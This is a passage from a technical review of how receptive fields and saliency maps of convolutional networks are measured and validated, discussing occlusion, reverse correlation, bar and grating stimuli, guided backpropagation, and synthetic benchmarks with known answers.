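For each unit, they searched 200,000 photographs for the ones that excited it most. They covered a small part of each chosen photograph with an 11 by 11 patch of random pixels and recorded the change in activation. Then they moved the patch by three pixels and repeated the measurement, which took about 5,000 altered copies per photograph. A channel's strongest response occurs at a different position in each photograph, so they lined up those positions before averaging the maps. The resulting field widths, in pixels, were:

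| Layer | Theoretical | Scene network | Object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

In the last of these layers, the measured field is 37 per cent as wide as the theoretical one and covers about 14 per cent of its area. The two networks learned different tasks from different photographs, yet the average widths of their fields never differ by more than 1.7 pixels. The shared architecture probably influences these widths more than the training does.

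For small fields, such as those in pool1, the measured width partly reflects the size of the patch, because a patch 11 pixels wide overlaps a 19-pixel field at 29 successive positions. In deeper layers, averaging over photographs matters more. If a unit responds to a wheel 40 pixels wide anywhere within a 70-pixel window, each photograph gives a map about 40 pixels wide, but the average map is about 70 pixels wide. The widths in the table therefore describe a unit's typical field over many photographs, and the region it uses in any one of them may be smaller.

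Zhou and colleagues also simplified whole photographs by removing one segment at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowered the correct class score least, and stopping when the network misclassified what was left. When the segments were objects that people had outlined, the bed remained in 87 per cent of bedroom photographs, the wall in 28 per cent and the window in 21 per cent. Beds are evidently important to the bedroom score. But a removed object may also have contributed to the original score, because if either of two objects is enough for the classification, the procedure may remove one and keep the other.

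### Why the fields are round and centred

Luo and colleagues show that their path-counting argument for why the middle of a field has more influence than its edge also holds for random weights. If each weight is an independent random number with mean zero and variance 1, positive and negative weights cancel on average, so the expected gradient at every pixel is zero, but its variance is positive. During backpropagation, each gradient is a sum of gradients from the layer above, each multiplied by an independent weight, so the variances of these terms add.

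For one row of pixels and four layers of width-3 kernels, the variances are

$$1,\ 4,\ 10,\ 16,\ 19,\ 16,\ 10,\ 4,\ 1$$

The typical gradient at the middle pixel is therefore $\sqrt{19}$, or 4.4, times the typical gradient at the edge. If we also assume that the ReLUs switch on independently of the weights and the gradients, they multiply all the variances in a layer by the same number and leave the shape unchanged. In simulations of 20-layer random networks, fields averaged over 100 sets of weights and inputs were close to a Gaussian, but the map of one unit in one network is rougher.

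Training widens effective receptive fields, but they remain smaller than the theoretical ones. Luo and colleagues trained a network to label every pixel of street scenes. Its top units have theoretical fields 505 pixels wide, but their effective fields were about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards.

We should therefore expect the map of an untrained deep unit to show a round blob in the middle of the field. If two mapping methods both produce such a blob, their agreement is weak evidence that either has found something the unit learned.

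### Gratings and reconstructed filters

An occlusion map shows where a unit is sensitive, but not which pattern it responds to most strongly. Physiologists often measure this selectivity with sinusoidal gratings, which are smooth stripes of a chosen orientation and spatial frequency (the number of stripes per unit of distance). Gratings can also test a filter that reverse correlation has recovered from other images. For example, the filter $(1,0,-1,0)$ gives a response of 2 to stripes that repeat every four pixels, $(1,0,-1,0)$, and 0 to stripes that repeat every two, $(1,-1,1,-1)$. If the filter is correct, the unit should respond more strongly to the wider stripes.

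*Reconstructed spatial receptive field structures by reverse correlation technique* (2021) describes this kind of comparison for VGG16. The study used gratings to measure each unit's tuning to orientation and spatial frequency, and natural images to measure its preference among image categories. It then estimated the receptive fields of all the convolutional units using an activation-weighted average and an activation-weighted covariance, which are the STA and STC under other names. In the third and fourth of the network's five convolutional blocks, the covariance analysis recovered fields that predicted the units' selectivity.

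The covariance's success in these middle layers makes sense because units there may respond to a pattern and its negative alike, as the contrast-invariant unit in AlexNet does, and an STA would then be blank. By the recurrence given earlier, the theoretical fields in VGG16 are 24 to 40 pixels wide in block 3, 60 to 92 in block 4 and 132 to 196 in block 5. For colour images, the largest covariance matrix grows from 645 million entries in block 4 to 13.3 billion in block 5, so the method needs much more memory and computation there.

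Gratings may also be a poor test that deep in the network. *Prune and distill* (2022) measured how much information VGG-16 units carry about the main orientation of the photograph patches in their receptive fields. This information peaked in early layers and then fell sharply, to below its level in an untrained network. If a unit's response hardly depends on orientation, a reconstructed filter has little orientation tuning to predict.

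A successful prediction is good evidence about the preferred pattern, because gratings look nothing like noise, but it isn't evidence about location. Moving the filter $(1,0,-1,0)$ one pixel to the right changes the grating phase it prefers but not the stripe width, so a filter in the wrong place can still predict orientation and frequency tuning perfectly.

One variant of reverse correlation preserves location and avoids the cancellation that blanks an STA. *Mapping models of V1 and V2 selectivity with local spectral reverse correlation* applies it to fitted models of neurons in the first two visual cortical areas. The stimuli are thousands of white-noise images with three possible pixel values. For each image, the experimenter measures the strength of each spatial frequency in a window around each location, then averages these spectra across images, weighting them by the response. An image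 and its negative have the same power spectrum, so their contributions add instead of cancelling. The method also avoids storing an entry for every pair of pixels, but it discards the exact arrangement of light and dark.

*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses a simpler method. It averages the image patches that activate a unit most, weighting each by its activation as a share of the maximum. This is a spike-triggered average (STA) restricted to these patches, without whitening to correct for correlations between pixels. It can therefore show things that usually appear beside the unit's preferred feature, such as the road under a wheel, even if they don't affect its activation.

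### Bars in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18

Physiologists often use bars to find a cell's receptive field. Fu tested whether bars can also locate the receptive fields of units in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18, an 18-layer network with skip connections.

The first set had 33,984 achromatic bars, either white on black or black on white, in eight orientations, three aspect ratios and four lengths. The lengths ran from 3/32 to 24/32 of the theoretical field's width, and the bars' positions covered the whole field. A second set of 135,936 bars added six colours and placed every bar on mid-grey. To make a map, Fu kept the bars that evoked more than half of the unit's maximum response, drew each one in white at its position, weighted it by the response and summed the results. The activations were taken before the ReLU and could be negative, so a second map used the bars with the most negative responses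 to outline suppressive regions.

To make a reference map for each unit, Fu searched 50,000 ImageNet photographs for the 100 patches that excited the unit most, computed a guided backpropagation map for each patch and averaged the maps. Fu made the suppressive reference map in a similar way from the most suppressive patches.

In AlexNet's second convolutional layer, Conv2, the two methods mostly agreed about location. Fu fitted a Gaussian to each map and compared the horizontal positions of the centres. Their correlation was 0.81 for the excitatory maps, using the 151 of 192 units for which both fits were good, and 0.56 for the suppressive maps. Results for the vertical positions were similar. The correlations fell in deeper layers of AlexNet and VGG16. In ResNet18 they rose and fell from layer to layer, which Fu suspects is due to the skip connections. The last layers are hard to interpret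 anyway because most of their theoretical receptive fields are larger than the image.

Fu also measured overlap, the area that both maps mark divided by the area that either marks. Overlap peaked in Conv2 for AlexNet and then fell, while in ResNet18 it peaked in the sixth convolutional layer.

Bars also drove the units weakly. For most AlexNet units, the best achromatic bar evoked less than half of the average response to the ten best photographs, and no unit responded more strongly to any bar than to its best photograph. For many units, no bar produced a positive response, so their maps were blank. Photograph patches outnumbered bars, since a Conv3 unit is applied at 169 positions in each image and the search covered over eight million patches. But if responses to bars and patches followed the same Gaussian distribution, the difference in number would lower the ratio of bar response to photograph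 response only to about 0.8, so most of the shortfall must come from the bars themselves.

Coloured bars improved the maps of some units. One unit in Conv3 responds to a magenta spot near the middle of its field, but achromatic bars mapped the field to the wrong side, while coloured bars located it correctly. But coloured bars did not change the overall decline. An index of colour sensitivity, based on swapping the colour channels of 1,000 photographs, also didn't predict which units the achromatic bars could map. Fu concludes that many deeper units need a combination of texture, colour and shape, and warns physiologists that bars may mislead them in higher visual areas too.

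Gratings made even worse location maps. Fu tried 113,280 circular grating patches and obtained large overlapping discs, because the map included the whole patch even if only a small part of it drove the unit. Fu also built a web page to find out whether a trained physiologist could do better than the automatic procedure. Anyone can use it to move a bar over a unit's field, hear simulated spikes, draw an outline and compare it with the reference.

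### How much of the decline is due to the bars

Part of the disagreement may come from how the maps were built. Showing a white bar on a black background changes the background as well as adding a bar. Suppose a unit has three input pixels and responds only to darkness in the first, so that $y = -x_1$, with white at $+1$ and black at $-1$. It responds with 1 to a black bar at pixel 1, and also to a white bar at pixel 2 or 3, because pixel 1 is then part of the black background. If the map shows all three bars in white, it is $(1,1,1)$, which wrongly marks the whole field. With a grey background, only the black bar at pixel 1 excites the unit, and the map is correctly $(1,0,0)$. This problem can distort the maps of individual units, but it can't explain the general decline, which Fu also found with coloured bars on grey.

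The correlation between centres also falls partly because the reference centres vary less in the deeper layers, where they stay near the middle of the field while the bar centres spread out. Suppose the true centres have a standard deviation of 10 pixels and bars locate them with an independent error of 7.2 pixels. The correlation is then 0.81. If the true centres vary by only 3 pixels and the bars are equally accurate, the correlation drops to 0.38. The average distance between the centres, as a share of the field's width, would better measure whether the bars had become less accurate. The falling overlap suggests that they had, although overlap also falls when one method draws larger fields than the other.

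Fu set the cut-off at half of the maximum response because cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.7 gave bar maps most like the guided backpropagation maps. This choice favours agreement, but the two kinds of map still disagreed in deep layers.

### Whether the reference is right

The thesis uses a saliency method to test maps made with bars, and its results in deep layers do not support using bars to test saliency maps. When the two maps disagree, either one could be wrong, or both could be right if the unit uses different parts of its receptive field for bars and for photographs. Guided backpropagation is a doubtful reference in any case, because its maps can stay the same when the top layers have their trained weights replaced with random ones.

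Another weakness is that Fu averaged the three colour channels of each guided map before taking absolute values. If a unit prefers red to green, the map's red, green and blue values at a pixel might be $(1,-1,0)$, which average to zero, so the reference would leave out a pixel that affects the unit. Taking absolute values first would avoid this.

Fu also doubted the reference, because most guided maps in Conv3 to Conv5 were featureless blobs in the middle of the field. To check them, Fu compared them with occlusion maps, which do not use gradients. The occlusion maps recorded the absolute change in response when noise patches a tenth of the field's width covered parts of the same top and bottom 100 photographs. In AlexNet, they correlated almost perfectly with the combined excitatory and suppressive guided maps.

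That result is less reassuring than it looks, because both maps use the same photographs and so share any bias in how those were chosen. The Pearson correlation also tends to be high for maps that are mostly blank, as Fu points out when introducing the measure. Suppose two maps have the values $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ at their two bright pixels. The correlation over those pixels is −1, but adding 98 pixels that are zero in both maps raises it to 0.80. Centred blobs can also correlate highly when their sizes differ. For example, two round Gaussian blobs in the middle of a square field, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 of the field's width, correlate at 0.82 although one has four times the area of the other.

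A better check would compare each unit's guided map with the occlusion maps of other units in the same layer. If these mismatched pairs correlate almost as well as the matched pairs, the high correlation in the matched pairs mainly reflects the shape all the fields share. Choosing new photographs for the occlusion maps would remove the other source of dependence.

The strongest evidence in the thesis for guided backpropagation is a correlation of 0.81 between the centres of its maps and those of the bar maps in Conv2. Fu treats this agreement as evidence for the bar maps. Receptive fields in Conv2 have distinct shapes and often lie off-centre. A bar map uses only stimuli and responses, while a guided backpropagation map uses altered derivatives computed on photographs, so the two methods are unlikely to produce the same errors in position. The correlation therefore suggests that both locate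 the fields roughly correctly. It supports using guided backpropagation only to locate fields in an early layer, since every map in the comparison discards sign.

In deeper layers, the bar maps are more likely to be wrong. They are based on weak responses, and their centres are scattered, although both path counting and occlusion put most deep fields near the middle. But a method could correctly place a field near the middle without using the trained weights, so this is little evidence that the guided maps are accurate in detail.

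### What a network with random weights would show

Fu reports no control with random weights in the main text or appendix. The experiment would be simple, since an untrained AlexNet would need its own top 100 photographs for each unit but the rest of the procedure would stay the same.

If guided and occlusion maps also correlate almost perfectly in the untrained network, their agreement comes from the architecture rather than from anything the network learned. Both maps could still be correct, because untrained units also have receptive fields, but their agreement would no longer support using guided maps to study learned features.

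The same control would test the explanation for the decline. If bars map units well at every depth of an untrained network, their failure in the trained one must come from what the units learned, as Fu believes. If bars fail at the same depths in both networks, the number of layers is enough to explain it. Overlap between maps would measure this better than correlation between centres, because the centres in an untrained network would probably vary too little.

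*Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Cheon, Baek and Paik, 2022) reports a related test of reverse correlation, which examined the last convolutional layer of 20 randomly initialised AlexNets. Of the 43,264 units in that layer, an average of 565 responded more strongly to pictures of toilets than to eight other kinds of object or to scrambled pictures. About 300 units responded most strongly to sofas, and about 300 to monitors. Some of these units responded to an object from any angle, while others responded more strongly to a particular view.

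Cheon and colleagues then mapped the untrained units by averaging images of blurred light and dark dots, with each image weighted by the unit's response. The resulting map resembled the object from the preferred view if the unit preferred one view, and the average of the views if it responded to all of them. Reverse correlation can therefore produce an object-like picture from an untrained unit.

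Reverse correlation should recover a unit's filter even when the filter is random, so this isn't a fault in the method. The resemblance is also partly due to selection. If a roughly linear unit responds strongly to pictures of toilets, its filter must overlap with those pictures, and a search through 43,264 random filters will find some that do. A recognisable map is therefore poor evidence of learning unless the experimenter compares it with maps chosen in the same way from an untrained network.

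### Artificial networks as a test of neuroscience's tools

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) says that receptive-field analysis is canonical in neuroscience and has become canonical for artificial networks too. Its wide use is not evidence that it works. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) argues that neuroscientists rarely check whether their standard analyses lead to a correct understanding of a neural system, and that artificial networks are a good place to check.

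Trained networks are practical for testing neuroscience tools because an experimenter can record every unit, alter any connection and repeat an experiment within minutes. Nobody can blame a tool's failure on inputs from an unrecorded brain region. A method for studying two species doesn't require their brains to work alike, and similarly the network only has to satisfy the tool's assumptions. This requirement rules out some tools, such as analyses of how random variation is shared between neurons, which make little sense for units that always give the same response to the same image.

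Lindsay proposes to judge a tool by what its results lead to. The worst outcome is a null or uninterpretable result. A result that gives some intuition but suggests no experiment is better, one that suggests a specific experiment is better still, and one that the experiment then confirms is best. To prevent selective reporting, researchers should choose the tools and networks in advance and publish every outcome.

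On this scale, the VGG16 study ranks near the top for blocks 3 and 4, because the grating tuning predicted from the reconstructed fields matched the measured tuning. Fu's study did not include a similarly clear test of its Conv2 maps, but one is possible. The experimenter could keep only the region that a map marks in new photographs, replace the rest with grey and measure how much of the unit's response remains. Comparing the bar map, the guided map and a centred blob of equal area in this way would show which best locates what the unit uses.

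Without the centred blob, that experiment would appear to confirm the guided map whenever covering the middle of a deep unit's field lowered the response, even though any centred map predicts the same result. A successful prediction supports a tool only if a reasonable alternative would have predicted something else, and Lindsay's scale does not require such an alternative.

Most people who develop a method first try it on data with a known answer. Lindsay thinks that not knowing how a trained network works can be an advantage, because a known answer may bias the analyst towards it, and simple test data favour methods that find simple mechanisms. This is a fair warning about networks built to have a known answer. But when a map from a trained network fails a follow-up experiment, it may be hard to tell whether the map or the experiment was wrong, and a known filter removes that doubt.

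Several earlier studies reviewed by Lindsay found that sharp tuning in artificial networks mattered far less for performance than expected, and sometimes went with worse performance, although neuroscientists have long assumed that sharply tuned cells are important for a task. Even a perfect receptive-field map of a unit is therefore no evidence that the classifier relies on that unit.

### Mapping studies since 2024

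More recent studies mostly use these methods to describe units and rarely to test saliency maps. *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* (2024) examined what drives units in the second layer of a network trained to read words. It combined each unit's weights with the activity of the first-layer units in its receptive field. Units tied to a fixed place in the image received input mainly from detectors of thin strokes, while units that code spaces received it mainly from detectors of broader edges between light and dark. This method is more informative than adding up kernels because it accounts for which inputs are active.

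Two studies apply gratings to newer kinds of network. *IRIS* (2026) tests vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches instead of sliding kernels across it. Its gratings fade out towards the edges and come in 720 combinations of 36 orientations, four phases and five spatial frequencies. The stripes are wide enough for the patches to sample them properly. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) uses gratings that fill the whole image to study units in "digital twins", networks fitted to recordings from the visual cortex of mice. Full-field gratings can measure a unit's tuning but not the position of its receptive field.

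The second study finds each unit's preferred orientation by averaging responses over phase and spatial frequency, then measures frequency tuning at that orientation. This can miss the best grating if the effects of orientation and frequency interact. For example, if vertical stripes evoke a response of 5 when wide and 0 when narrow, while horizontal stripes evoke 3 at both widths, the averages are 2.5 and 3. The procedure then selects horizontal and misses the wide vertical stripes, which drive the unit most strongly. With only a few hundred or a few thousand gratings, an experimenter can check the full grid of responses for such cases.

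## Networks and images built so that the right answer is known

A few right answers are known for any convolutional network, so a saliency method can be checked quickly before anyone builds a network or a set of images for the purpose. The first-layer kernels are exact filters, and pixels outside a unit's theoretical receptive field cannot influence that unit.

### Checks that any network supplies

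If a first-layer unit is on, its gradient map is its kernel, placed at the unit's position in the image. SmoothGrad multiplies the kernel by the share of noisy copies of the image that switch the unit on. Integrated gradients also multiplies each weight by its pixel's difference from the baseline. For example, with a black baseline, a unit with the kernel $(2,-1)$, no added constant and pixel values of $(3,1)$ gets scores of +6 and −1. Dividing these scores by the pixel values gives back the kernel.

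These comparisons catch ordinary coding errors, such as swapped colour channels, lost signs or a map that is one pixel out of place. They can't catch the errors of guided backpropagation, which start in the second layer. In these comparisons it also returns the kernel, because its backward pass starts with a signal of +1 and goes through only one ReLU, so there is no negative signal to discard.

Some bad methods also satisfy the rule that pixels outside the receptive field must score zero. The gradient, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and LRP all satisfy it automatically, because they send signals backwards only along connections that exist in the network. If one of them gives a nonzero score outside the field, the code has a bug.

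Methods that score whole regions can give nonzero scores to pixels outside the receptive field. If an occlusion map assigns the change in response to every pixel under an 11-pixel-wide patch, it can mark pixels up to 10 positions outside the field. LIME usually gives one score to each superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, so when a superpixel straddles the edge of the field, its pixels outside the field get the same score as those inside. RISE gives every irrelevant pixel a score equal to the mean response unless the experimenter subtracts that mean.

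Grad-CAM breaks the rule because it averages gradients over positions. Suppose a late layer has one channel with two positions, both with an activation of 4, and the class score depends only on position 1. The gradient is $(1,0)$, which averages to a channel weight of 0.5, so the map is $(2,2)$. Half the credit goes to position 2, which has no effect on the score.

This error is hard to prove in an ordinary deep classifier because the receptive field of a class score covers the whole image. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) avoids this problem by cutting connections. Its test, DiFull, first appeared in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) and arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid. The network processes each photograph separately, and each has its own classification head, the final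 part of the network, which turns features into class scores. The score for the top-left photograph therefore can't depend on the other three.

The same class appears at the top left and the bottom right, to catch methods that highlight anything typical of the class whether or not the network used it. Grad-CAM fails this way in one example, marking a butterfly at the bottom right that could not have influenced the score. This happens because the channels that respond to butterflies are active in both places, and Grad-CAM uses the same averaged weight for a channel at every position.

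Rao and colleagues score a map by the share of its positive values that falls in the correct cell, which is 0.25 for a uniform map and 1 for a perfect one. They made 2,000 maps per method for each version of the test, using photographs that the networks, VGG19 and ResNet152, had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. An older version of the test, the Grid Pointing Game, leaves the connections between cells intact. In one of its grids, dogs of two different breeds appeared in opposite corners, and both raised the network's score for the first breed, so a map that marked the second dog may have been right. DiFull removes this ambiguity by cutting the connections.

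Rao and colleagues also found that some comparisons between methods had been unfair. Grad-CAM is usually applied to the last convolutional layer, where it explains only the classification head, while gradient methods explain the entire network. When they applied all methods at the same layers, the differences between some of them essentially disappeared.

A perfect DiFull score is weak evidence that a map is accurate, because the gradient gets one automatically, and so does a map that fills the correct cell evenly. To find out whether a method marks the right pixels within the cell, we need to know how the network uses the pixels there.

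### A unit with a suppressive pixel and an unused pixel

Take the two-ReLU unit from the account of guided backpropagation and add a third pixel that it ignores:

$$f(x) = \max(0,x_1) - \max(0,x_2)$$

At $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$ the response is 1, whatever the value of $x_3$. The methods give the following results:

| Measurement | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 |
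| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| White-noise STA | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Change when the pixel is set to zero | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2 | −1 | 0 |

We computed the STA from noise with mean zero and variance 1. The two ReLUs have the same mean response, so $f$ averages zero and we can't divide by the total response. The table instead lists the covariance between each pixel and the response. These values are half as large as the gradient because each ReLU is on for half of the noise images. Comparing raw values would therefore make the two maps seem to disagree, even though they have the same shape.

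Guided backpropagation misses pixel 2, although removing that pixel doubles the response. Correlation is a poor way to detect this error, because the guided map has a correlation of 0.87 with the gradient over the three pixels, which many people would accept as good agreement. A deletion test may also miss the error, since both maps rank pixel 1 first and removing that pixel lowers the response from 1 to −1. The check on unused pixels doesn't help either, because every method gives pixel 3 a score of zero. The error becomes obvious only if we look at the sign and size of each pixel's effect.

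Setting pixel 1 to zero has twice the effect of setting pixel 2 to zero, but the gradient has the same magnitude for both. Both results are correct because the gradient is the effect per unit of brightness, and pixel 1 is twice as bright. For this unit and this image, dividing each change by the pixel's value and reversing the sign gives the gradient exactly. This would not hold if either ReLU switched on between zero and the pixel's current value.

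The choice of image also matters. At $x_1=2$ and $x_2=-1$, the second ReLU is off and the gradient is $(1,0,0)$, the same as the guided map, so testing guided backpropagation only on images like this would reveal no fault. The STA around zero would still show pixel 2 as suppressive, so it would differ from the gradient even though neither is wrong.

The STA also needs enough noise images to show that pixel 3 is unused. With 1,000 images, pixel 3's estimated score has a standard error of about 0.026, which is small compared with 0.5. With ten images, the standard error would be 0.26, and pixel 3 could easily look relevant.

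### Recovering known filters from simulated cells

Neuroscientists test their mapping methods similarly, by simulating cells whose filters they have chosen. Ukita, Yoshida and Ohki (2019), in *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network*, simulated 30 simple cells, 70 complex cells and 10 rotation-invariant cells, which respond to a striped patch at any orientation. Each simple cell had one Gabor filter followed by a ReLU. Each complex cell took the square root of the summed squares of two Gabor outputs, and each rotation-invariant cell took the largest output of 36 Gabor filters with orientations spaced 5 degrees apart.

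The stimuli were 2,200 natural images, reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. Ukita and colleagues presented every image to each cell four times, adding fresh Gaussian noise to each response to make the cell about as variable as a real neuron. They averaged the four responses to each image and trained a small convolutional network to predict the averages. They then searched for an image that maximised the network's output, starting from random images and repeating the search 100 times for each simple or complex cell and 1,000 times for each rotation-invariant cell.

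The images Ukita and colleagues found had nearly the same orientations as the true filters, with a circular correlation of 0.92. From one search to the next, the light and dark regions stayed in almost the same places for a simple cell but shifted for a complex cell. They used this difference to correctly identify 89 per cent of the simple cells and 85 per cent of the complex cells. A regularised linear estimate, a close relative of the whitened STA, worked for the example simple cell but gave a vague image without clear light and dark regions for the example complex cell. Theory predicts this failure when a cell responds the same way to a pattern and its negative. White-noise stimuli gave almost the same results, so the failure was not caused by using natural images.

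These figures exclude the cells that the network predicted poorly. Ukita and colleagues kept a cell only if its predicted and actual responses correlated above 0.3, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. This kept 19 of the 30 simple cells, 47 of the 70 complex cells and 9 of the 10 rotation-invariant cells. They had set the strength of the simple and complex cells' filters at random, from zero upwards, and added noise of a fixed size, so many of the excluded cells probably had weak responses. The orientation match is therefore good evidence about cells with a clear signal.

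Their comparison of filter shapes is more lenient because, for each true filter, they reported the similarity of the generated image that resembled it most. With 100 or 1,000 attempts at a 100-pixel pattern, some resemblance will occur by chance. Comparing each cell's images with another cell's filters would show how much resemblance to expect by chance.

For complex cells, the right answer is less definite because different pairs of filters can give the same response. The response $\sqrt{(x\cdot f_1)^2+(x\cdot f_2)^2}$ doesn't change if we replace the two filters with a rotated pair, such as $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(f_1-f_2)/\sqrt2$. Experiments on the cell can therefore recover the plane that contains the filters, but not the original pair.

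Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization*, varied the number of filters instead of the type of cell. Each synthetic neuron applied one or more 9 by 9 filters inside a 20 by 20 image, passed each result through a ReLU and summed the outputs. The researchers added noise whose variance was a tenth of the filter output. They used 10,000 white-noise images for training and another 2,000 for testing.

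With one filter, all the methods predicted the test responses almost perfectly. As the number of filters grew, convolutional networks stayed about as accurate, but pursuit regression got worse. Pursuit regression finds the single filter that best predicts the response, subtracts its contribution and fits the next filter to what remains. Even the first filter it finds can be wrong. For a neuron that computes $\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)$ from white noise, a quadratic curve predicts the response best along the direction $(1,1)$, which matches neither true filter.

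The convolutional networks could predict accurately without finding the true filters. In the example that Wu and colleagues show, the kernels inside the fitted network were too noisy to interpret, although an image of the whole network's preferred input agreed with the true filter. This can happen because many different sets of kernels can add up to the same function. A good prediction score therefore can't validate the parts of a fitted model, and a map of the model's overall behaviour can be right even when its individual kernels look wrong.

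The kernels were clean because the first layer was fixed in advance, using a dictionary of shapes learned from natural images. In the example, the kernel with the highest importance score, 0.782, matched the true filter. But some of the synthetic neurons had filters taken from the same kind of dictionary. For those neurons, the candidate kernels already included the true filter or one close to it, so a match is weak evidence that the method would find a filter unlike any in the dictionary.

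### Shapes planted on backgrounds that carry no information

A simulated cell has known filters, but it isn't an image classifier. Most benchmarks for saliency maps instead place a known object in an image, train a classifier to recognise it, and count the object's pixels as the correct map.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, use images of six classes of shape, namely filled and empty circles, squares and triangles. Each shape has a random colour, size, rotation and position, and the backgrounds come from the crowded *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The distribution of backgrounds is the same for all six classes, and the test backgrounds do not appear in training. Four networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy on the test images. Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that the networks must be using the shapes and that including the background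 in a map is "definitely an error".

A mask of the shape is a reasonable guide to the general area that matters, but a poor standard for individual pixels. The background contains no information about the class, but the network may need it to find the shape's edge. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0, x_1-x_2)$, where $x_1$ is the last pixel of the shape and $x_2$ is the first pixel of the background. When $x_1 > x_2$, the correct gradient at the background pixel is −1. The network may also ignore much of a filled shape, since the outline is enough to tell a square from a circle.

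Domeniconi and colleagues used the masks mainly to find out which evaluation metrics can be trusted on ordinary photographs, where no correct map is available. They made maps with ten methods, measured the cosine similarity between each map and its mask, and checked which metrics agreed with that similarity. Average Drop, a popular metric that multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the class probability falls, agreed least. Its weakness is that a map of all ones leaves the image unchanged and so gets a perfect score.

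ROAD, which did better, removes pixels from most to least important and in the reverse order, and blends each removed area with its surroundings to avoid sharp artificial edges. But it uses only the pixels' ranking. When Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in one map to the power of 1/8, which makes a concentrated map look much more diffuse, the ROAD score stayed at 0.71. Their own metric, ARCC, fell from 0.83 to 0.63. It combines ROAD with measures of how compact a map is and how much the map changes after the image is masked. ARCC agreed best with the masks in their own images, but it and ROAD were about equal on another synthetic dataset.

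The backgrounds in *XAI-TRIS* are harder to dismiss as irrelevant. Its 64 by 64 images contain T-shaped or L-shaped tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. The backgrounds are independent noise, noise blurred over about 10 pixels, or ImageNet photographs. Blurring makes the noise beside a shape correlate with the noise under it, so a classifier can use the surrounding pixels as suppressor variables to subtract the noise under the shape.

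The four tasks have 40,000 images each. In the linear task, a T appears near the top left or an L near the bottom right. The multiplicative task uses the same shapes, but they scale the background instead of adding to it. Another task moves and rotates the shapes at random. In the last task, XOR, both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they are both brighter or both darker, or one of each.

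XOR is a useful test for methods that rely on covariance because the relevant information is in pairs of pixels, one from each shape. Each pixel on its own has the same distribution in both classes, so its covariance with the class is zero. An STA, or the pattern that Kindermans and colleagues use, would therefore be blank even for a unit that outputs the class perfectly.

*XAI-TRIS* compares sixteen saliency methods on logistic regression, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, using only models with at least 80 per cent accuracy. As a control that many earlier evaluations lacked, it includes four maps made without using the model, which are the outputs of two edge detectors, random noise and the image itself. Popular methods often failed to do significantly better than random maps or edge detectors, and the three types of model could give very different maps for the same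 problem. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* reuses the XAI-TRIS images and adds brain scans with artificial lesions, where the shapes are less regular and the backgrounds more realistic.

### When the network ignores the planted answer

The saliency maps in *XAI-TRIS* differed between models, which could mean that the saliency methods were unreliable or that the models used different pixels. The main objection to planted shapes is that the experimenter knows which pixels carry information about the class, but not which of them the network uses.

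In the linear task, for example, a network can use only the top left of the image and output "L" whenever the T is missing. A correct map of this network would mark only the T's 256 pixels. The benchmark, however, counts the pixels of both shapes as important, which is 512 of 4,096 before their edges are blurred. One of its scores, precision, is the share of the 512 highest-scoring pixels that belong to either shape. Only 256 pixels in the correct map would score above zero, and the other 256 would be drawn from pixels tied at zero, so the map's precision would be little more than 0.5.

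*XAI-TRIS* acknowledges that a model may use only part of the planted information and that a map showing only that part would be equally correct. Another of its scores, importance mass accuracy, therefore measures the share of the map's total importance that lies on the planted pixels. The map of the T alone would score 1. But a correct map for a network that subtracts background noise would still score below 1, because the network uses pixels outside the shapes.

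Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, also distinguish the truth about how the data arose from the truth about which features influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on the wrong ones. A saliency map that explains a network should match the second.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) trained two groups of convolutional networks on images of geometric shapes or dinosaurs against textured backgrounds. One group was trained on balanced images, in which every combination of object, colour and background was equally common. The other was trained on imbalanced images, in which some objects appeared more often with certain backgrounds, so the background helped to predict the class.

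DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the pixel values put 94 to 96 per cent of their importance on the object for the balanced images, but only 50 to 53 per cent for the imbalanced ones. The saliency methods were the same, so the networks had probably learned to use the background. Average accuracy was higher on the imbalanced images, at 92.5 per cent compared with 86.2. If we took the object as the right answer in both cases, we would count maps as wrong for correctly showing that a network used the background.

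Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with vision transformers, and for balanced images the share of attribution on the object was only 68 to 71 per cent. They suggest that transformers attend more freely to distant parts of an image. The maps may also be less accurate for transformers. We can't tell from the object masks which explanation is right, because nobody wrote the networks' weights by hand or tested what happened when the background changed.

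### Networks with handwritten weights

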